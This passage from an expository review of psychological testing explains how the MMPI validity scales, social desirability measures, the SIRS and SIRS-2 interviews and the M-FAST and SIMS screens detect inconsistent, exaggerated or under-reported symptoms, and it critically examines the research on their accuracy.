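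INF therefore serves a different purpose from the MMPI's F scale, despite the similar name. F items often describe strange experiences that a very ill person may really have. INF items have little to do with mental illness, so a patient with schizophrenia who reads carefully should answer most of them as other people do. A high INF score suggests carelessness, confusion or an unusual reading of the items more than exaggerated illness. Someone who feigns depression has no reason to give odd answers about food, and may score low on both INF and ICN.

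### Consistent distortion

A person who distorts consistently will pass all of these scales. Suppose a claimant who sleeps well decides to report insomnia. He marks "false" for "I sleep well most nights" and "true" for "I lie awake for hours". Both answers are untrue, but they are consistent with each other. If he reads carefully and sticks to his story, he will contradict himself on about 2.5 of the 50 pairs in the example, about the same number as an honest person would.

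Pitta cites a study by Wetter and colleagues in which random answering raised VRIN scores but over-reporting did not. A high F score with a low VRIN score is therefore unlikely to be the result of carelessness, though over-reporting and severe illness both remain possible explanations.

Data from a hospital clinic in Chicago suggest that people commonly pass the consistency scales while over-reporting or under-reporting. Phillips, Kent and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between subjective cognitive concerns and objective neurocognitive performance*, studied 233 patients who had passed both VRIN-r and TRIN-r. On the other validity scales, 55 of them (24%) had scores that the researchers classed as definite over-reporting or under-reporting. No independent evidence shows how many of the 55 were really distorting their answers.

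### Other causes of inconsistent answers

High scores are fairly common in ordinary practice. Phillips and colleagues excluded 25 of the 267 patients who took the MMPI-2-RF, about 9%, because VRIN-r or TRIN-r reached T = 80. The true rate in that clinic may be higher, since another 126 patients never took the test, mostly because of significant cognitive impairment. In *The Multidimensional Personality Questionnaire's Inconsistency Scales Identify Invalid Profiles Through Internal Statistics* (2017), the scales flagged 132 of 1,258 people in an emergency department's waiting room, or 10%.

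Most of these people may have been cooperating, since poor reading or weak English could explain their answers. Pearson gives the MMPI-3's reading level as grade 4.5, and the test has a Spanish version with its own norms. The adolescent forms require a fifth- to seventh-grade reading level on average, but some items are considerably harder. Pitta notes that a reading test beforehand can prevent many of these problems.

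A person who skips a row on a paper answer sheet can also produce results that look random, because their honest answers are then matched to the wrong questions. Poor eyesight and fatigue can have similar effects. Finishing quickly is a useful clue to carelessness. Adolescents need at least 40 minutes for the MMPI-A, so one who finishes much sooner has probably not read it properly.

Even willing test takers sometimes answer at random. In a study that Pitta reviews, 73% of adolescents admitted to giving at least one random answer on the MMPI-A. Their most common reasons were trouble choosing an answer or understanding an item, rather than trouble paying attention.

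Pitta cites research by Stukenberg and colleagues in which acutely psychotic patients gave more inconsistent answers, and she notes that some inconsistency is to be expected from them. Fixed answering is almost always deliberate, according to other work she reviews, but a severely ill person may get stuck on one answer while trying to cooperate. Tellegen also pointed out that some people behave differently across situations, so two answers that look contradictory may both be true.

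These causes need different responses. Someone who cannot read the items may be able to take a recorded version, someone who lost their place can take the test again, and someone in an acute psychotic episode may need treatment before any questionnaire is useful. If the VRIN score is above the cut, the psychologist should not interpret the other scales, including the over-reporting scales. VRIN does not identify the cause, so the psychologist should talk to the person to find out what went wrong.

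## Scales for people who present themselves as too good

A parent in a custody dispute or an applicant for a pilot's job has good reason to appear psychologically healthy. If they read every item carefully and deny their problems, they pass the consistency scales and score low on the infrequency scales. Psychologists therefore detect under-reporting with separate scales that measure claims of implausible virtue and defensiveness, called L and K on the MMPI.

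### The L scale

Hathaway and McKinley took the idea for the L scale (short for "lie") from Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May, who studied honesty in American schoolchildren in the 1920s. Hartshorne and May asked children about behaviour that adults praise but few children manage all the time, and treated many perfect answers as a sign of lying.

The L scale has 15 items about small failings that most people admit. Two invented examples are "I have put off answering a letter" and "I have been pleased when a rival did badly". Each answer of "false" scores one point. Many honest people deny two or three, but someone who denies twelve is either exceptionally virtuous or not telling the truth.

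The purpose of L is easy to guess, so an educated person who wants to make a good impression can admit to the late letter and still deny drinking heavily.

### The K scale

Meehl developed the K scale for his doctoral dissertation, according to *A Great Pioneer of Clinical Science Remembered* (2005), and published it with Hathaway in 1946. They started with 25 male and 25 female psychiatric patients whose MMPI profiles looked normal. They compared these patients' answers with those of the general reference group and kept 22 items on which the two groups clearly differed. They then added eight more items because severely depressed patients and patients with schizophrenia scored too low on the first version.

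The K items are subtler than the L items. They deal with worry, irritability and distrust of other people, and all but one of the 30 add to the score when marked "false". An invented example of such an item is "Criticism bothers me for days".

Meehl and Hathaway assumed that the 50 patients looked normal because they were guarded. But some of them may have answered honestly and looked normal because the MMPI measured their problems badly.

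### The K-correction

Meehl and Hathaway wanted to use K to repair the clinical scores as well as to flag guarded people. On five of the clinical scales, the psychologist adds a fraction of the K score:

corrected raw score = raw score + w × K

| Clinical scale | Weight w |
|---|---|
| Hypochondriasis (worry about the body) | 0.5 |
| Psychopathic Deviate (rebellious or antisocial behaviour) | 0.4 |
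| Psychasthenia (anxiety and obsessive worry) | 1.0 |
| Schizophrenia (disturbed thinking and withdrawal) | 1.0 |
| Hypomania (excessive activity) | 0.2 |

For each scale they adjusted, the developers chose the weight that best separated patients with the disorder from the reference group. They did not adjust the other clinical scales because no weight improved this separation.

The K score serves here as a *suppressor variable*, which improves a prediction by removing error from another measure. Suppose two men each give 10 answers that count towards the Schizophrenia scale, but the more open man has a K score of 10 and the more guarded man has a K score of 22. Adding K gives them corrected scores of 20 and 32, a 12-point difference even though they reported the same number of symptoms. The reference group's scores include the same correction, so a person with an average K score gains nothing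 relative to that group.

If the second man was hiding symptoms, the correction makes up for some of them, but if he was just calm and confident, it makes him appear to have symptoms he does not have. The correction therefore works only if K measures guardedness and not health. However, well-adjusted people tend to score higher on K.

The MMPI-2 kept the K-correction, though psychologists could also plot uncorrected scores. The restructured clinical scales of 2003, which the MMPI-2-RF and MMPI-3 use, have no K-correction. Researchers who compared test scores with therapists' ratings had mostly found that the correction did not help. The weights also came from psychiatric patients in the 1940s, and the developers had warned that other settings might need different ones. Shorter versions of K and L, called K-r and L-r, remain as validity scales.

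The MMPI-2 also has a 50-item Superlative Self-Presentation scale (S), which James Butcher and Kyunghee Han published in 1995. They compared men applying for jobs as airline pilots with men in the general sample, and kept items that the applicants answered differently. High scorers describe themselves as serene, patient, contented and morally faultless. The applicants had a reason to describe themselves this way, but they were probably also calmer than most people, so the S scale may measure both favorable self-presentation and actual calmness.

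### How well the scales detect under-reporting

A 1992 meta-analysis by Ruth Baer and colleagues found that under-reporters scored about one standard deviation higher than honest respondents on the MMPI's under-reporting scales. Baer and Miller's 2002 meta-analysis of the MMPI-2 found an average difference of 1.25 standard deviations, according to Gonzalez, Novo and Farrajota's *Detecting underreport in real-world assessment contexts* (2022). With a difference that size, a cut score that passes 90% of honest respondents flags about 49% of under-reporters.

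The F scale did considerably better against over-reporting, with a d of 2.21 even when the comparison group was genuine patients. Hawes and Boccaccini (2009), in *Detection of Overreporting of Psychopathology on the Personality Assessment Inventory*, found smaller effects of 1.48, 1.15 and 1.13 for the PAI's three over-reporting measures.

Under-reporting is harder to detect because a person who denies symptoms looks like a healthy person. On the infrequency scale of twenty rare symptoms from the first section, someone who denies all twenty gets a T score of 42, as do about a third of honest healthy people. A low score is therefore too common to be evidence of under-reporting. Test developers have to ask about virtues and composure instead, but a person can hide one serious problem without claiming either.

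In *CAT-PD and MMPI-3 Validity Scales Detect Simulated Overreporting and Underreporting*, Tartak, Emery and Simms (2025) tested the MMPI-3 and the CAT-PD, an inventory of traits found in personality disorders. They randomly assigned 484 students and online volunteers to answer honestly, over-report or under-report. Both kinds of distortion raised the scales meant to detect them, with effect sizes from 1.04 to 4.87, and also changed the clinical scores. The two questionnaires were about equally accurate.

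These volunteers were not patients, which probably made the under-reporters easier to detect. A healthy person told to look better has few problems to deny, so they have to claim unusual virtue or composure, while an ill person can look better just by appearing average.

Gonzalez, Novo and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Consultation in the Workplace*, compared 238 patients who saw a psychologist provided by their employer with 272 working patients at public clinics. All had asked for help. The workplace patients, who had jobs in transport companies and the security forces, averaged T = 48 on K-r, and the clinic patients averaged 42. A typical clinic patient could therefore play down enough problems to gain eight points and still score only 50, the public average, which is well below the usual cut score of 60.

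Gonzalez and colleagues classed 15% of the workplace patients as possible under-reporters, about five times the rate in the clinics. They suggest that workplace patients under-report because they fear for their jobs, which is plausible. But the clinic patients were twice as likely to be on sick leave and scored higher on every clinical scale. The researchers matched the groups on age, schooling and type of problem but not on severity, so milder illness among the workplace patients may explain some of the difference on K-r.

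### Settings where high scores are normal

Parents in custody disputes tend to score high on L and K. In one study, 49 such parents averaged almost T = 60 on both L-r and K-r. In *MMPI-2-RF Profiles in Child Custody Litigants*, Mazza, Burla and colleagues (2019) tested 400 parents whom Italian courts had sent for assessment. The table shows how many reached T = 65.

| Scale | Custody parents | General reference group |
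|---|---|---|
| L-r (uncommon virtues) | 18.3% | about 10% |
| K-r (good adjustment) | 20.0% | about 10% |
| Demoralization | 1.3% | about 8% |
| Dysfunctional negative emotions | 1.5% | about 8% |
| Ideas of persecution | 14.3% | about 8% |

The demoralization result is the most informative. High scores were only about a sixth as common among parents in custody disputes as in the general public, although these parents should be at least as unhappy. Their raised persecution scores have an innocent explanation, since a parent in a lawsuit really does have someone working against them.

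Mazza and colleagues judged about 44% of the parents' profiles "possibly underreporting" and therefore worthless. They describe these profiles as having T scores of at least 65 on L-r and at least 60 on K-r, but that cannot be right, because only 18.3% of the parents reached 65 on L-r. The 44% presumably counts parents who reached either cut score. If scores were normally distributed, between 16% and 23% of the general public would also reach at least one, so the rule would throw out many ordinary profiles.

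A correctly flagged profile may still be useful. If a father has high L and K scores, the psychologist cannot take low clinical scores as evidence that he has no problems. But if his depression score is high despite his guardedness, the psychologist can still interpret it, though it may understate how depressed he is.

Under-reporting is also common among job applicants. A 2022 study by Gonzalez and colleagues compared 344 people being assessed by organisations, many for recruitment, with 339 community volunteers and 695 psychiatric outpatients. Under-reporting was most common in the organisational group, which also had lower average clinical scores than the volunteers. Baer and Miller estimated that about 30% of people under-report in settings such as job selection and custody evaluation.

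The researchers concluded that the best indicator was a T score of 65 or more on L, K and S together, because it separated the three groups best and was associated with lower clinical scores. Neither result shows that the people it flagged were dishonest, since healthy people would also have low clinical scores. The organisational group was 92% male with an average age of 27, and the outpatients were mostly women with an average age of 40. The researchers adjusted for age and sex in their analyses of average scores, but no adjustment can distinguish healthy people from people who deny their problems.

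The choice between one scale and several depends on which mistake is worse. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that an employer with many applicants and few posts may exclude someone for a single high score, even though this loses some honest applicants. In a clinic or a court, where a wrong label can do serious harm, they would guard against false alarms as much as possible.

Mazza and colleagues recommend using norms collected in the setting where the test is given. Suppose a mother in a custody case has a T score of 68 on L-r relative to the general public. If custody litigants average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, her T score relative to other litigants is 50 + 10 × (68 − 60) / 10 = 58. The psychologist can then write that she presents herself favourably, but not much more so than other parents in her position.

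Such norms prevent psychologists from treating an ordinary reaction to a custody dispute as a personal fault, but the ordinary reaction may still be dishonest. If nearly all litigants hide some problems, a mother who hides as many as the average litigant will score 50 on the new norms, even though her clinical scores will still be too low.

### Style or substance

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people who score high on these scales are distorting their answers (response style) or describing themselves accurately (substance). Those who hold the substance view argue that many high scorers really are well adjusted, devout or conventional, so a devout woman who says she never swears may be telling the truth.

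*A New Scale of Social Desirability Independent of Psychopathology* (Crowne and Marlowe, 1960) introduced what became the most popular scale for detecting people who present themselves as too good. An earlier scale by Allen Edwards drew its items from the MMPI, so a student could score high simply by having no symptoms. Crowne and Marlowe instead wrote items about approved but uncommon behaviour. This removed the confusion with mental health, but people who behave unusually well could still score high by answering honestly.

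Uziel and Schmidt-Barad (2023), in *Impression management in daily life*, review evidence that high scorers really have the good qualities they claim. If high scorers were distorting their self-descriptions, their friends should agree with those descriptions less than low scorers' friends do with theirs. Several studies found no such difference. People who know high scorers well describe them as reliable and trustworthy, and experiments that test for cheating support that description. High scorers are also more likely to be religious and to stay married, and less likely to abuse drugs or alcohol.

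Uziel and Schmidt-Barad's own study is weaker evidence. They asked 154 students three times a day for ten days whether they were alone and how much self-control they had at that moment. Students who scored high on the scale reported slightly more self-control when they were with other people (0.11 points on a five-point rating), while those who scored low reported about the same in both situations. Uziel and Schmidt-Barad conclude that the scale measures a real ability to control oneself in company. But the self-control ratings were also self-reports, so a student who wanted to look good could have exaggerated both on the scale and in the ratings.

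Evidence from volunteers does not establish what the scales measure in a courtroom or a job interview. Volunteers have little to gain from looking good, so most of the differences between their scores may well reflect character. Custody litigants score a standard deviation higher on average than other people, most likely because they have an incentive to look good. In a high-stakes setting, a high score probably reflects both character and incentive, and the psychologist cannot tell from the score how much each contributes.

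### Self-deception and impression management

The psychologist Delroy Paulhus proposed that some people who describe themselves too favourably believe what they say. He distinguished *self-deceptive enhancement*, an honest but inflated view of oneself, from *impression management*, a deliberate attempt to look good to other people. His questionnaire, the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, has 20 items for each, such as "My first impressions of people usually turn out to be right" for self-deceptive enhancement and "I never swear" for impression management.

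Gonzalez and colleagues apply the distinction to the MMPI-2-RF, treating L-r as a measure of impression management and K-r as a measure of self-deception. On that reading, a high K-r score would not mean that someone lied. A father who often loses his temper but believes he never does is under-reporting without trying to fool anyone.

Researchers have usually controlled for impression management and left self-deception alone, because self-deception also affects how people behave outside the test. Uziel and Schmidt-Barad suggest in their review that this may be backwards. They argue that impression management scales mostly measure character, while self-deception scales pick up more unfounded claims, such as claims to have great self-control. The two scores correlated at 0.39 in their student sample. *Revisiting the balanced inventory of desirable responding* describes the two-part model as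 well supported, but notes that some studies found a different structure.

### Whether the scales improve prediction

For a psychologist who has to make a decision, the practical question is whether knowing someone's L or K score makes their other scores more useful. McGrath and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for Response Bias as a Source of Error Variance in Applied Assessment*, looked for studies that had tested this. Such a study needs a clinical or personality score (X), a measure of distortion (B), and an outcome (Y) that does not depend on the questionnaire, such as job performance. The researchers can then fit an equation:

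Y = a + bX + cB + dXB

If the distortion scale (B) works as a suppressor, adding it to the equation makes the self-report score (X) a better predictor of the outcome (Y). If it works as a moderator, the interaction coefficient (d) differs from zero, which means that X predicts Y more or less strongly depending on the level of distortion. For example, a depression score might predict later sick leave among open people but not among guarded ones.

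McGrath and colleagues sifted about 4,000 potential studies and found only 41 that ran such a test, according to *Response bias* (2010), a commentary by a forensic psychologist. None involved real custody cases or criminal trials. The team had enough studies to conclude that support for the scales was weak in personality assessment and the workplace, but too few to conclude anything about emotional disorders, disability claims or forensic examinations. A small set of studies suggested that random or careless answering does reduce accuracy.

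They offered several possible explanations: the scales may be poor measures of distortion, distortion may be too rare or too common to show an effect, or the outcomes may have been badly chosen. They also argued that psychologists should not keep using the scales just because the evidence is unsettled, since false alarms do harm. The commentary mentions research in which these scales disproportionately excluded qualified applicants from ethnic minorities.

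In a 2011 reply, Martin Rohling and six colleagues called the review misleading. They argued that the reviewers had set criteria that excluded most of the relevant research, misread some of the studies they included, and cited the literature selectively. In their view, a large body of work supports validity scales, most strongly in neuropsychology. Several of them, including Ben-Porath, had developed such tests.

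The reply is more convincing for over-reporting and for PVTs than for L and K. Much of the research it defends shows that a test can identify people who exaggerate or perform below their ability, which is useful to a psychologist deciding whether to trust a result. But this research does not show that an applicant's high L score makes the rest of their profile less accurate.

Morey, in *Response bias in assessment of psychopathology*, objects instead to the limitations of the method that McGrath and colleagues relied on, and argues that the existing studies do show moderation. One limitation is statistical power. Suppose a depression score correlates 0.5 with therapists' ratings among honest patients but only 0.2 among under-reporters, and 20 of a study's 200 patients are under-reporters. Even if the researchers knew exactly who the under-reporters were, the study would have only about a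 27% chance of finding a significant difference between the two correlations. With an imperfect scale the chance would usually be lower, so we would expect many null results even if L and K worked.

A large study of childhood trauma supports this argument. *Minimization of Childhood Maltreatment Is Common and Consequential* examined a questionnaire that includes a short scale measuring claims of an ideal childhood. Reported maltreatment was less closely related to clinical outcomes in people who scored high on this scale. The effect was small, but the researchers think it is visible mainly in large samples with many high scorers, which would explain why some earlier studies missed it. They also found no cut score that separated valid from invalid answers, because people minimised to different degrees.

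## The Structured Interview of Reported Symptoms

An interview lets a psychologist ask how bad a symptom is, look for signs of it, and repeat a question later, none of which a questionnaire allows. The best-known interview for detecting feigned mental disorders is the 172-question Structured Interview of Reported Symptoms (SIRS). The psychologist Richard Rogers, who also led the pooled analysis of the MMPI-2 scales, published it with two colleagues in 1992.

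Many psychologists call the SIRS the gold standard for detecting feigning. Green and Rosenfeld (2011), in *Evaluating the Gold Standard*, suspect that the label comes partly from the impressive accuracy figures in research done before the test was published. A second edition, the SIRS-2, came out in 2010. It kept the same questions but changed the scoring rules, and forensic psychologists argued about those rules for the next decade.

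### Unlikely and amplified presentation

In 1984 Rogers reviewed the signs that clinicians claimed could identify feigned mental illness, many of which rested on case studies. *Advancing Detection Strategies for Feigned Mental Disorders Across the Decades*, a history of the subject, traces the field's framework to an article from that year. Some of the signs performed poorly when tested. *Assessment of Malingering among Servicemembers with a Focused Examination of Explanatory Models* (Rogers, Chang and Pan, 2022) reports that one of them, an illness that began and ended suddenly, detected feigning much less well than other strategies, so the SIRS no longer includes it.

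The remaining strategies fall into two families. *Unlikely presentation* means reporting symptoms that are rare among real patients, absurd symptoms, or odd combinations of ordinary ones. *Amplified presentation* means reporting real symptoms that are implausibly numerous or severe.

Unlikely symptoms should produce fewer false positives than amplified ones because, as with the MMPI's Fp scale, illness should hardly raise a person's score on them. Severely ill people have many of the amplified symptoms and find some of them unbearable, so the scores of honest patients and feigners should overlap more on those.

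The amplified scales should catch careful feigners whom the unlikely scales miss. Suppose the woman who says she has PTSD after an armed robbery at her shop is feigning and has read about the disorder. She will not claim anything bizarre, but she cannot learn from a list of PTSD symptoms how many of them a typical patient has at once, or how many a patient would call unbearable. If she guesses too high, the amplified scales can detect it.

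Neither argument is conclusive. Some patients do have bizarre symptoms, especially those with dissociative disorders, which disrupt memory or the sense of identity. And an examinee who claims only a few PTSD symptoms at moderate severity will pass both kinds of scale.

### What the psychologist asks

Suppose the woman takes the SIRS. The psychologist asks about specific problems, such as trouble falling asleep, and if she says yes, asks whether the problem is unbearable. "No" scores 0, "yes" scores 1 and "unbearable" scores 2. Later the psychologist repeats these questions and notes any answers that have changed. Other questions cover broader and stranger experiences. She also has to give opposites and rhymes for simple words, and the psychologist watches how she moves and speaks.

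The answers feed eight primary scales. The example questions here are invented.

| Primary scale | Family | What raises the score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare symptoms | Unlikely | Symptoms that psychiatric patients seldom report | "Do your hands feel like someone else's for days at a time?" |
| Symptom combinations | Unlikely | Real symptoms that seldom occur together | "Do crowds terrify you and also make you want to give a speech?" |
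| Improbable or absurd symptoms | Unlikely | Claims too outrageous to be true | "Do the pigeons outside know your bank balance?" |
| Blatant symptoms | Amplified | Obvious signs of mental illness | "Do you hear voices?" |
| Subtle symptoms | Amplified | Problems that most people would not link with mental illness | "Do you put off small chores?" |
| Selectivity of symptoms | Amplified | Reporting many of a set of 32 symptoms | |
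| Severity of symptoms | Amplified | Calling many of the 32 unbearable | |
| Reported versus observed symptoms | Amplified | Claims about movement or speech that the psychologist can see are wrong | "Have you been stammering since we sat down?" |

Rogers counts the last scale among the amplified scales, but *Comparability of SIRS and SIRS-2 Classifications with External Response Bias Criteria* (Tylicki, 2016) places it with the unlikely scales. Either choice is defensible, since the scale measures a contradiction between a claim and a fact.

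Five supplementary scales describe how the person answered. They cover admitted dishonesty with clinicians, denial of everyday worries, failure on the opposites and rhymes, overly precise symptoms (such as a headache that always starts at ten past four) and changed answers. In an early study by Rogers and colleagues, psychiatric inpatients and suspected malingerers did not differ on admitted dishonesty, denial of everyday worries or overly precise symptoms.

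### Comparing the two families

A study of a Chinese translation of the interview tests both arguments. In *Detection of malingering*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2013) gave the translation to 40 psychiatric inpatients, 40 students who answered honestly, and 40 students whom they had told about common symptoms and asked to feign mental illness. They also gave it to 100 people at two forensic centres, 20 of whom forensic experts suspected of malingering.

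The table shows average scores. The effect sizes were calculated from the group means and standard deviations because the ones Liu and colleagues report do not match those figures.

| Scale | Simulating students | Honest inpatients | d | Suspected malingerers | Honest forensic examinees | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10.2 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 7.4 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Combinations | 11.7 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 0.7 |
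| Absurd | 9.3 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Blatant | 18.5 | 8.7 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 8.4 | 1.2 |
| Subtle | 13.9 | 8.1 | 1.8 | 15.0 | 7.9 | 2.5 |
| Selectivity | 18.4 | 11.0 | 1.3 | 16.0 | 9.5 | 2.0 |
| Severity | 6.8 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 9.7 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Reported versus observed | 6.1 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 0.5 | 3.7 |

The inpatients' scores support the first argument. They scored 14% to 37% of the simulators' average on the three unlikely scales, but 45% to 60% on the four amplified scales from blatant to severity. Being ill therefore produces about half of a feigner's score on amplified symptoms and much less on unlikely ones. Simulators and inpatients differed by an average of 2.9 standard deviations on the unlikely scales and 1.5 on those four amplified scales.

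The order reverses among the forensic examinees, who averaged 1.5 on the unlikely scales and 2.0 on the amplified ones. The suspected malingerers made only half as many absurd claims as the students but called more symptoms unbearable. The second argument predicts this pattern for people who have more at stake and take more care.

This evidence is weaker than the inpatients' scores because there were only 20 suspects, and the experts chose them after interviewing them and reading police information. An expert may well become suspicious of someone who complains about everything or describes a tremor that nobody can see. The amplified scales would then separate the groups well whether or not the experts were right.

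PAR, which publishes the SIRS-2, says the interview can show whether a person is exaggerating the severity of symptoms or inventing them. That seems reasonable when only one family of scales is high, but many feigners both exaggerate and invent.

### From scores to a classification

Each primary scale has four ranges: genuine, indeterminate, probable feigning and definite feigning. On the original SIRS, the psychologist classifies a person as feigning if at least one scale is in the definite range or at least three are in the probable range. If only one or two reach the probable range, the result is indeterminate unless the total score is 76 or more, in which case the psychologist can classify the person as feigning.

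The three-scale rule is less strict than it looks because the selectivity and severity scales reuse answers from the blatant and subtle scales. A very distressed person who says yes to most of the 32 symptoms raises their scores on several scales at once, so three scales in the probable range may amount to one piece of evidence.

Rogers and colleagues gave the SIRS to inpatients at a trauma programme in Dallas. According to Palo Alto University's *SIRS-2 Not as Useful as SIRS for Identifying Feigned Psychopathology*, which summarises a later study, the interview wrongly flagged a relatively high share of these patients, most of whom had dissociative symptoms, as feigning. The SIRS-2 was meant to fix this problem.

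The second edition adds three scores:

- The Rare Symptoms Total (RS-Total) counts rare symptoms from questions that do not belong to any primary scale.
- The Modified Total Index (MT Index) is the sum of the scales for rare symptoms, symptom combinations, absurd symptoms and blatant symptoms.
- The Supplementary Scale Index (SS Index) is the sum of four supplementary scales, leaving out changed answers.

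The psychologist then works through a decision tree with five outcomes.

| Outcome | Main requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Feigning | Raised primary scales, plus a high RS-Total or an MT Index above 45 | The pattern is typical of feigned mental disorder |
| Indeterminate-Evaluate | One or two scales in the probable range and an MT Index of 22 to 45 | Feigning is more likely than not, and the psychologist should investigate further |
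| Indeterminate-General | One or two scales in the probable range and an MT Index of 13 to 21 | The result is inconclusive, with no increased likelihood of feigning |
| Disengagement | SS Index below 4 | The person barely took part, and feigning is more likely than not |
| Genuine | None of the above | There is no sign of an effort to over-report |

Disengagement applies to people who try to defeat the interview by saying no to nearly everything. Honest people admit to many everyday worries, and the honest students in Liu and colleagues' study averaged about 21 on the four scales that make up the SS Index.

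Suppose the woman from the shop scores in the probable range on three amplified scales, reports few rare symptoms and has an MT Index of 30. The original SIRS would classify her as feigning, but the SIRS-2 would not, because her RS-Total and MT Index are both too low. RS-Total and three of the four scales in the MT Index measure unlikely symptoms, so the second edition relies much more on that family. If the arguments about the two families are right, the SIRS-2 should wrongly flag fewer patients but miss more of the feigners who are careful.

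The scores from Liu and colleagues suggest that the interview may miss quite a few people who feign. Adding up the four averages gives an MT Index of about 50 for simulating students, 33 for suspected malingerers and 17 for both groups of honest patients and examinees. The average student is above the cut of 45, but the average suspect falls in the Indeterminate-Evaluate range. Some suspects would still count as feigning because of a high RS-Total, which Liu and colleagues do not report.

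Even a clear result is only evidence about feigning and does not establish the motive. In the training course *Assessment of Malingering*, Rogers (2011) told examiners to evaluate the external goal instead of assuming it.

### Accuracy in different groups

The SIRS-2 manual gives a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97.5%. Liu and colleagues found that the Chinese version flagged 17 of the 20 suspected malingerers, a sensitivity of 85%, and none of the honest people in either part of their study. Finding no false positives among 80 forensic examinees is compatible with a true false-positive rate of nearly 4%, so this result does not contradict the manual's rate of 2.5%.

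Liu and colleagues give the sensitivity for simulators as 20% in the text but 60% in the discussion. The lower figure is probably a mistake, because their table of results shows that the interview flagged 24 of the 40 students. Either way, the interview missed a larger share of students than of suspected malingerers, perhaps because the students knew little about mental illness or had nothing to gain (researchers often get different results from simulators and real examinees). Liu and colleagues classified everyone by the rule of the original SIRS, so none of these figures shows how well the new decision tree works.

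An American prison study found the opposite pattern. According to Tylicki, John Edens and colleagues gave the original SIRS to inmates in 2007. The test flagged 90% of the inmates the researchers had asked to feign and none of the controls. In the prison's mental health unit, it flagged only half of the inmates staff suspected of feigning and passed only 60% of the patients psychiatrists considered genuinely ill.

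The poor results in the unit may be partly due to errors by the prison staff. If they were no better at spotting feigning than the clinicians who tried to identify actors simulating PTSD, even a perfect test would often have disagreed with the prison staff's judgments. The figures still make it hard to accept 97.5% as the specificity for very ill prisoners.

### The dispute over the second edition

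Two forensic psychologists, Steven Rubenzer (2010) and Gregory DeClue (2011), criticised the manual soon after it appeared. Tylicki reports their main points. DeClue objected that the manual gives no demographic details of the people in the validation data. Rubenzer objected that it hardly explains how those people were classified as feigning, and he recalculated the false-positive rate as 3.6% instead of 2.5%. The makeup of the sample matters more than this small correction, since 208 of the 522 cases were inpatients with multiple traumas, who are unlike most people facing trial.

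Rubenzer's most important objection is that the accuracy figures exclude indeterminate cases. Suppose 100 feigners take the interview, and the psychologist classifies 54 as feigning, 33 as indeterminate and 13 as genuine. Sensitivity looks mediocre at 54% if researchers count everyone, but very good at 81% (54 of 67) if they exclude the indeterminate cases.

The first number in that example comes from a study by Anthony Tarescavage and David Glassmire (2016), summarised by Palo Alto University, of 263 defendants in a high-security hospital. They classed 39 defendants as presumed feigners because they had exceeded strict cut scores on at least one other measure of feigning. The original SIRS flagged 34 of the 39 (87%) and the SIRS-2 flagged 21 (54%). Across the whole sample, the two editions gave the same classification in only 54% of cases, mainly because people classified as feigning on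 the first edition were indeterminate on the second.

Debbie Green, Barry Rosenfeld and Brian Belfi (2013) found a similar trade-off in 114 defendants and 36 paid simulators. Tylicki recounts that the RS-Total requirement kept two of seven genuine patients with raised primary scales from being misclassified, but also missed two suspected feigners and three simulators. The MT Index identified no feigners, which is consistent with the low average among Liu and colleagues' suspects.

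Tylicki rescored existing interviews from disability claimants and criminal defendants, all of whom had counted as feigning on the original SIRS.

| SIRS-2 outcome | 37 claimants | 105 defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Feigning | 5 | 52 |
| Indeterminate-Evaluate | 2 | 34 |
| Indeterminate-General | 14 | 15 |
| Genuine | 16 | 4 |

The figures for claimants contain an error. When Tylicki excluded one claimant with inconsistent answers, the reported number classified as feigning fell from five to one and the number in Indeterminate-Evaluate rose from two to six. Removing one person cannot produce these changes. At most 5 of the 37 remained in the feigning group.

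Tylicki argues that the reclassified people's high MMPI-2-RF scores show they were still over-reporting. The evidence about the defendants is convincing. The Fp-r scale measures symptoms that are rare even among patients, and defendants who moved to Indeterminate-Evaluate averaged T = 109 on it, almost the same as the 111 averaged by those who stayed in the feigning group. The average was still 110 after Tylicki removed everyone with inconsistent answers.

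It is much less convincing for the claimants. The 16 who became "genuine" averaged 109 on F-r, which real distress can raise, but only 71 on Fp-r. Some may have been honest people whom the first edition had wrongly flagged, in which case the revision did what Rogers wanted.

In *A Detailed Analysis of SIRS Versus SIRS-2 Critiques* (2020), Rogers and colleagues replied to the comparison studies. Their main complaint is that the researchers merged the SIRS-2's categories instead of following its decision rules, which they argue makes the results inapplicable to the SIRS-2. This complaint has some merit. An Indeterminate-Evaluate result means that feigning is more likely than not and that more investigation is needed, so counting it simply as a miss is too harsh.

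But leaving such cases out, as the manual does, is too generous to the test. The complaint about merging categories also doesn't explain why the SIRS-2 classified fewer presumed feigners as feigning, since merging the other categories doesn't change what counts as feigning. Samples from several forensic settings show the same loss of sensitivity. The gain in specificity is less certain. Tarescavage and Glassmire found that more honest patients passed the SIRS-2, but they considered their honest group inadequate for measuring specificity.

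Psychologists can no longer buy the original SIRS, according to Tylicki, so most will use the second edition, the SIRS-2. A result of "feigning" on the SIRS-2 is probably stronger evidence than the same result on the original was. An indeterminate result should leave the question open. Tarescavage and Glassmire advise still treating feigning as a strong possibility after a result of Indeterminate-Evaluate in particular.

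### Two short screens

Because the full interview is long, many psychologists first use a shorter test to decide who needs it. The Miller Forensic Assessment of Symptoms Test (M-FAST) is a 25-question interview that Holly Miller published in 2001. The Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (SIMS), which the man in the truck case passed, is a 75-item true-false questionnaire that screens for feigned depression, psychosis, neurological impairment, memory problems and low intelligence.

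Detullio, Messer and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Miller Forensic Assessment of Symptoms Test (M-FAST)*, pooled 25 comparisons of over-reporters with other people. The average difference was 2.26 standard deviations. It was 3.82 in studies from the test's development and 2.03 in independent studies, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. Detullio and colleagues therefore advise psychologists to rely on the independent research.

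For the SIMS, van Impelen, Merckelbach and colleagues (2016), in *Biased Symptom Reporting and Antisocial Behaviour in Forensic Samples*, give a sensitivity of about 91% and a specificity of about 65% at the usual cut score. With 100 feigners and 100 honest people, the two screens would do roughly this:

| | M-FAST, 6 or more | SIMS, above 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Feigners flagged | 83 | 91 |
| Honest people flagged | 15 | 35 |

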